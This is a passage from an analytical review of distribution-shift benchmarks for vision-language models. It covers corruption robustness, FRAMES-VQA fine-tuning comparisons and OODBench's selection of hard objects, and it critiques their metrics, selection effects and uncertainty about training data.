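| TCL, fine-tuned | yes | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | yes | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| TCL, zero-shot | yes | 24.2 | 11.0 |

Zero-shot CLIP's performance dropped the least on corrupted images, and BLIP's dropped the least on corrupted text. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's large training set explains its result. At one point they call BLIP the most robust model for both images and text, which doesn't match their figures for images.

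The two rows for TCL show how little we can learn about attention from these figures. Both rows have the same architecture, yet fine-tuning on Flickr30K cut the loss on corrupted images from 24.2% to 10.0%. That difference is larger than the one between CLIP and any fine-tuned model except ViLT.

A relative loss can also be a poor guide to which model to use. Fine-tuned TCL's score fell from 573.4 to 516.2 out of 600, while zero-shot CLIP's fell from 533.7 to 499.2. TCL lost more but still did better on the corrupted images. MMI also isn't adjusted for the score that guessing would give. If a model's accuracy on a two-choice task falls from 80% to 50%, it is no better than guessing, but its MMI is only 37.5%. Unlike effective robustness, MMI also isn't adjusted for how much other models with similar ordinary accuracy lose.

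Zoom blur was the most harmful image change across the tasks, and changing individual letters was the most harmful text change. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in image-only classifiers and text-only language models, so much of the weakness probably arises while a model processes each input separately, before cross-modal attention could help. They also plotted BLIP's attention for a few pictures, and zoom blur moved the attention for words such as "glasses" away from the right place. If the blur had already damaged the image features, the misplaced attention could be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

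Corrupting the inputs lets a researcher compare the same photograph and caption before and after, with nothing else changed. The method would suit a comparison of architectures trained on the same data, but Qiu and colleagues tested released models that had been trained differently. The corruptions are also artificial, whereas a blind user's photograph may be blurred, badly framed and too dark at once. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no natural shifts. Most of their models date from 2021 to 2023, so the losses are weak evidence about current systems.

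### Moving to another dataset

Huang and colleagues used existing VQA datasets as the source of shift in their FRAMES-VQA benchmark. They fine-tuned PaliGemma on VQA v2, then tested it on six "near" datasets, which mostly derive from VQA v2, and three "far" ones. They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. FTP and SPD are fine-tuning methods that limit how far the weights can move:

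| Accuracy (%) | What changes | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | nothing | 54.4 | 86.3 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| **Near** | | | | | |
| IV-VQA | an irrelevant object is missing | 64.0 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| CV-VQA | a relevant object is missing, which changes the answer | 44.7 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | wording of the question | 50.1 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
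| VQA-CP | answer frequencies | 54.3 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| VQA-CE | shortcuts from image and question fail | 30.7 | 71.7 | 64.1 | 73.5 |
| AdVQA | people wrote questions that a model got wrong | 30.5 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| **Far** | | | | | |
| TextVQA | the model must read text | 14.9 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 43.6 |
| VizWiz | photographs and questions from blind users | 16.8 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| OK-VQA | the answer needs outside knowledge | 28.6 | 48.3 | 51.1 | 50.1 |

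Each dataset changes more than its label suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 94.4% accuracy on IV-VQA, eight points higher than on VQA v2. Removing an irrelevant object from a photograph should not make a question easier, so IV-VQA probably contains easier questions to begin with. Measuring the effect of the editing would require the model's accuracy on the same questions with the original photographs.

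The researchers trained on VQA v2, from which VQA-CP takes its questions, so the VQA-CP result does not test changed answer frequencies in the original sense. VQA-CP's test set has more questions (219,928) than VQA v2's validation set (214,354), so some of the test questions must have been in the training data. Accuracy was almost the same on both sets, which is unsurprising given this overlap.

### Measuring the size of the shift

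To estimate how far each dataset is from VQA v2, Huang and colleagues average the vectors in PaliGemma's last layer for each input. They hide the question to get image features, hide the image to get question features, and show both to get joint features. They then average the inputs' Mahalanobis distances from VQA v2 over each dataset.

CV-VQA does not fit the correlation between distance and accuracy described earlier. It had the smallest distances, even though accuracy on it was 17 points lower than on VQA v2. The researchers suspect its small size or a problem with the dataset. Alternatively, the distance may not reflect the relevant change. If an editor removes one of three zebras and the question asks how many there are, the picture still looks ordinary but the right answer is different.

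### The effect of the fine-tuning method

The comparison in FRAMES-VQA is between ways of fine-tuning a single model. Linear probing trains only the final layer, and LP-FT follows this with training of the rest. WiSE-FT averages the weights before and after fine-tuning. FTP limits how far each layer may move from its original weights $\theta_0$. If the distance to the new weights $\theta_t$ exceeds a limit $\gamma$, FTP moves them back along a straight line:

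$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_0 + \frac{\theta_t - \theta_0}{\max\left(1, \lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert / \gamma\right)}$$

If a layer has moved a distance of 10 and the limit is 4, it keeps 40% of the change. SPD pulls a layer back only when the next training step would partly undo the layer's movement so far.

Accuracy on the far datasets averaged 30.2% with linear probing, 31.2% with LP-FT, 33.9% with WiSE-FT, 37.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 38.9% with SPD and 41.9% with FTP. With the same architecture and training questions, the choice of method changed accuracy by almost 12 points. FTP gained on the far datasets but lost 4.5 points on VQA v2.

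Even ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on every dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning kept PaliGemma's original structure and training objective. Learning the expected answer format may also have helped. In their supplement, LLaVA scored only 3.3% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning, perhaps because it replied in sentences and was scored against answers of a word or two.

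The LLaVA results also weaken the case for FTP. On the far datasets, it averaged 26.2%, compared with 28.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 30.0% for SPD. The researchers used only a tenth of VQA v2 for this test. They also fine-tuned all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data and report 95.8% on VQA v2, nearly ten points more than LoRA achieved with the full training set. They don't explain this jump. Overlap between the sampled training and validation questions could be the cause and should be ruled out.

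### Attention within and between modalities

In Huang and colleagues' study, the ratio of attention on the question to attention on the image also varied with the fine-tuning method. For question tokens, it was 1.89 overall after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.93 with SPD and 2.72 with FTP. For image tokens, it was 0.75, 0.61 and 0.92, so both kinds of token attended mostly to their own modality. SPD had the lowest ratio for image tokens and the best results on near shifts, while FTP had the highest ratio for question tokens and the best results on far shifts. The researchers therefore suggest that robust models may benefit from attending more within each modality than across them.

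Their other methods don't fit this idea well. LP-FT's ratio for question tokens was 2.39, well above that of ordinary fine-tuning, but its far accuracy was more than six points lower. Across the five fine-tuned versions with published ratios, the correlation between this ratio and far accuracy is only about 0.2.

Question length may also confound the finding that question tokens attend more to the image on distant inputs. The ratio uses total attention, so a longer question may score higher just because it has more tokens to share attention among. Huang and colleagues report no comparison between questions of equal length.

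### Collecting objects that other models miss

*OODBench*, a benchmark from February 2026, covers objects that are present in a picture but weakly connected to its main subject, or that appear in an unusual form. The first kind could be a traffic cone at the edge of a street scene, and the second a badly deformed bicycle. The pictures, in which people had already labelled the objects, come from two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and two of driving scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes.

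To find such objects automatically, the researchers use CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each label fits the picture. They justify this by showing that an ideally trained contrastive model would give image $x$ and label $c$ the score

$$f^*(x, c) = \tau \log \frac{p(x, c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} + b(x)$$

The fraction is the same ratio that an ideal classifier learns from random pairs, with a label in place of the question. The term $b(x)$ depends only on the image, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest for a given image. But it could matter when the same threshold applies to different images, and the benchmark also uses a threshold.

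A model flags an object if its score is below 0.05 or if the label of an object that isn't in the scene scores higher. Suppose a street scene contains a car, a pedestrian and a traffic cone but no bus, and the scores are 0.70 for "car", 0.16 for "bus", 0.12 for "pedestrian" and 0.01 for "traffic cone". The model flags the cone because its score is below 0.05, and the pedestrian because "bus" scores higher.

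Taken literally, the second rule would flag every object except the one with the highest score, including a bus parked beside the car. The researchers probably applied it more narrowly. When they lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 on nuScenes, the number of hard items fell from 9,882 to 4,274, which is hard to explain if the ranking rule had already flagged nearly every object.

An object flagged by both models is "hard", and one flagged by only one is "simple". After checking samples by hand, the researchers produced about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple questions. Each object has two questions, one asking whether it is in the image and one asking whether it is not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

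| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
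| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |

Every model scored 22 to 33 points lower on the hard items than on the ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-VL did four points better on the hard items than on the simple ones, although the researchers say that accuracy always fell from simple to hard. All ten models are at least a generation old, so the table doesn't show how current systems would do.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on hard items from 59.1% to 69.3% for InternVL2 and from 63.5% to 73.5% for Gemini. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%. The scoring may have contributed to this drop, because the researchers looked for the words "yes" and "no" in each reply, and a long explanation can contain both.

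### Recognising, counting and comparing

The benchmark also has a sequence of questions called basic-to-advanced. A model must first recognise that an object is present, then count how many there are, and finally say whether there are more of one object than of another. It gets credit for the comparison only if it also counted correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | Recognise | Count | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
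| GPT-4o, ordinary | 94.8 | 48.3 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o, hard | 76.4 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| InternVL2-8B, ordinary | 87.6 | 51.1 | 33.4 |
| InternVL2-8B, hard | 56.7 | 40.2 | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, ordinary | 81.4 | 38.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, hard | 44.2 | 21.7 | 13.5 |

The researchers report the largest drop on comparisons, but in percentage points all ten models lost the most on recognition. Assuming a model must recognise an object to count it correctly, GPT-4o counted correctly in 51% of the ordinary cases where it recognised the object and in 47% of the hard ones. For InternVL2, the share rose from 58% in ordinary cases to 71% in hard ones. The main difficulty added by the hard items therefore seems to be noticing the object, since counting was already difficult in ordinary pictures.

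### Whether the selection creates the drop

Choosing test items that one model gets wrong can lower another model's accuracy even if the items are familiar. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 objects. If their errors are unrelated, the second model misses about 10 of the first model's 100, so it still scores 90% on them. If the models share 50 errors, the second scores 50% on the selected objects and 94% on the rest. This gap comes from the shared errors, which may occur because the models have related image encoders or because some objects are tiny or half hidden and almost any model would miss them.

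The results don't clearly indicate that a shared encoder is the main cause. *OODBench* lists CLIP as the image encoder of LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, and their drops of 22 and 24 points were among the smallest. But the models differ in so many other ways that this comparison doesn't rule out an effect.

The researchers checked the selection by replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with GroupViT and LiT and repeating the process on COCO. The accuracy of the four models they tested changed by at most 2.2 points, so the benchmark doesn't depend on CLIP in particular. But GroupViT and LiT also learn by matching images with text, and they may have the same weaknesses.

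They also varied the number of selecting models. Accuracy was highest on items chosen by one model, lowest with two, and somewhat higher again with three or four for most of the models tested. They chose two because they took the lower accuracy as a sign that the items were closer to being truly out-of-distribution. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on this choice.

A further check compares the hard items with objects that confused YOLOv8, an ordinary object detector. The two sets had little in common, with only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO items in both, or 4.1%. The results for five of the nine models in this comparison show how much the selecting model matters:

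| Accuracy on COCO (%) | Ordinary | Missed by CLIP and BLIP-2 | Confusing for YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.9 | 74.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.9 | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.8 | 65.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 70.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini | 91.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 |

LLaVA-NeXT beat Gemini by almost 8 points on the first set of difficult objects and lost to it by 29 on the second. Across all nine models, the correlation between the performance drops on the two sets was −0.65. The researchers conclude that their items are a different kind of data from ordinary hard examples. But both sets consist of objects that some model found difficult, so the reversal could come from using contrastive models to select one set and a detector to select the other. Either way, someone who tested only one set could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is more robust.

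AdVQA also selects questions that a model answered incorrectly. This is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to compare architectures, unless the models used to select the questions are equally unrelated to every architecture being compared.

### When the training data are unknown

An input is out-of-distribution only in relation to particular training data. For BUTD, researchers could identify that data, since the detector and the VQA model learned from known datasets. Developers of most current models don't publish a complete list of their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a kind of picture was rare in training or absent from it. The traditional solution, holding out a class of objects, doesn't work because, as with CLIP, pretraining on web data covers too many classes.

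*OODBench* tries to check its items against training data where possible. For 50 models with sufficiently detailed records, it applies its selection method to COCO's training images, which these models had used, and searches the captions, conversations and other annotations for any mention of each selected object. For 49 of the 50 models, the estimated share of mentioned objects is at most 5%, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. Only 27 models meet a limit of 2%.

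This is useful evidence that training rarely drew attention to these objects, but it doesn't show that the objects were unfamiliar. Suppose a photograph shows a birthday party with a clock in the corner, and no annotation mentions the clock. The photograph paired with the word "clock" then counts as out-of-distribution, even though the model trained on that photograph and on thousands of captioned clocks in other photographs.

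The check also covers only two of the ten models in the main results, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. From the 49 successes, the researchers infer with 95% confidence that at least 89% of comparable models would pass. That calculation treats the models as independent, but 13 of them are versions of InternVL2 or InternVL2.5, and related versions are likely to share much of their training data.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers had to rely on the models' behaviour. They shuffled the labels "ordinary" and "out-of-distribution" 2,000 times, and no shuffle produced a drop in accuracy as large as the real one. The two models' drops were also similar in size to those of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. The drop is therefore not due to chance, but any set of harder questions would also lower accuracy. The objects that confused YOLOv8 did so, even though the researchers regard them as in-distribution.

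If a test defined unfamiliar inputs as those the tested model gets wrong, no model could be robust to them, because any input it got right would count as familiar. *OODBench* uses other models' errors instead, so the tested model can get an unfamiliar input right, but the benchmark still infers unfamiliarity from failure.

The other two constructions also can't define shift relative to a model's pretraining data. Web data includes many blurred photographs and captions with typing errors, so Qiu and colleagues' corruptions may not be new to a model trained on it. Huang and colleagues know what PaliGemma saw during fine-tuning, which makes VQA v2 a clear reference point for that stage, but their distances don't measure how familiar a picture was from pretraining. All of these benchmarks also build on public datasets, so a later model may have trained on the test questions themselves.
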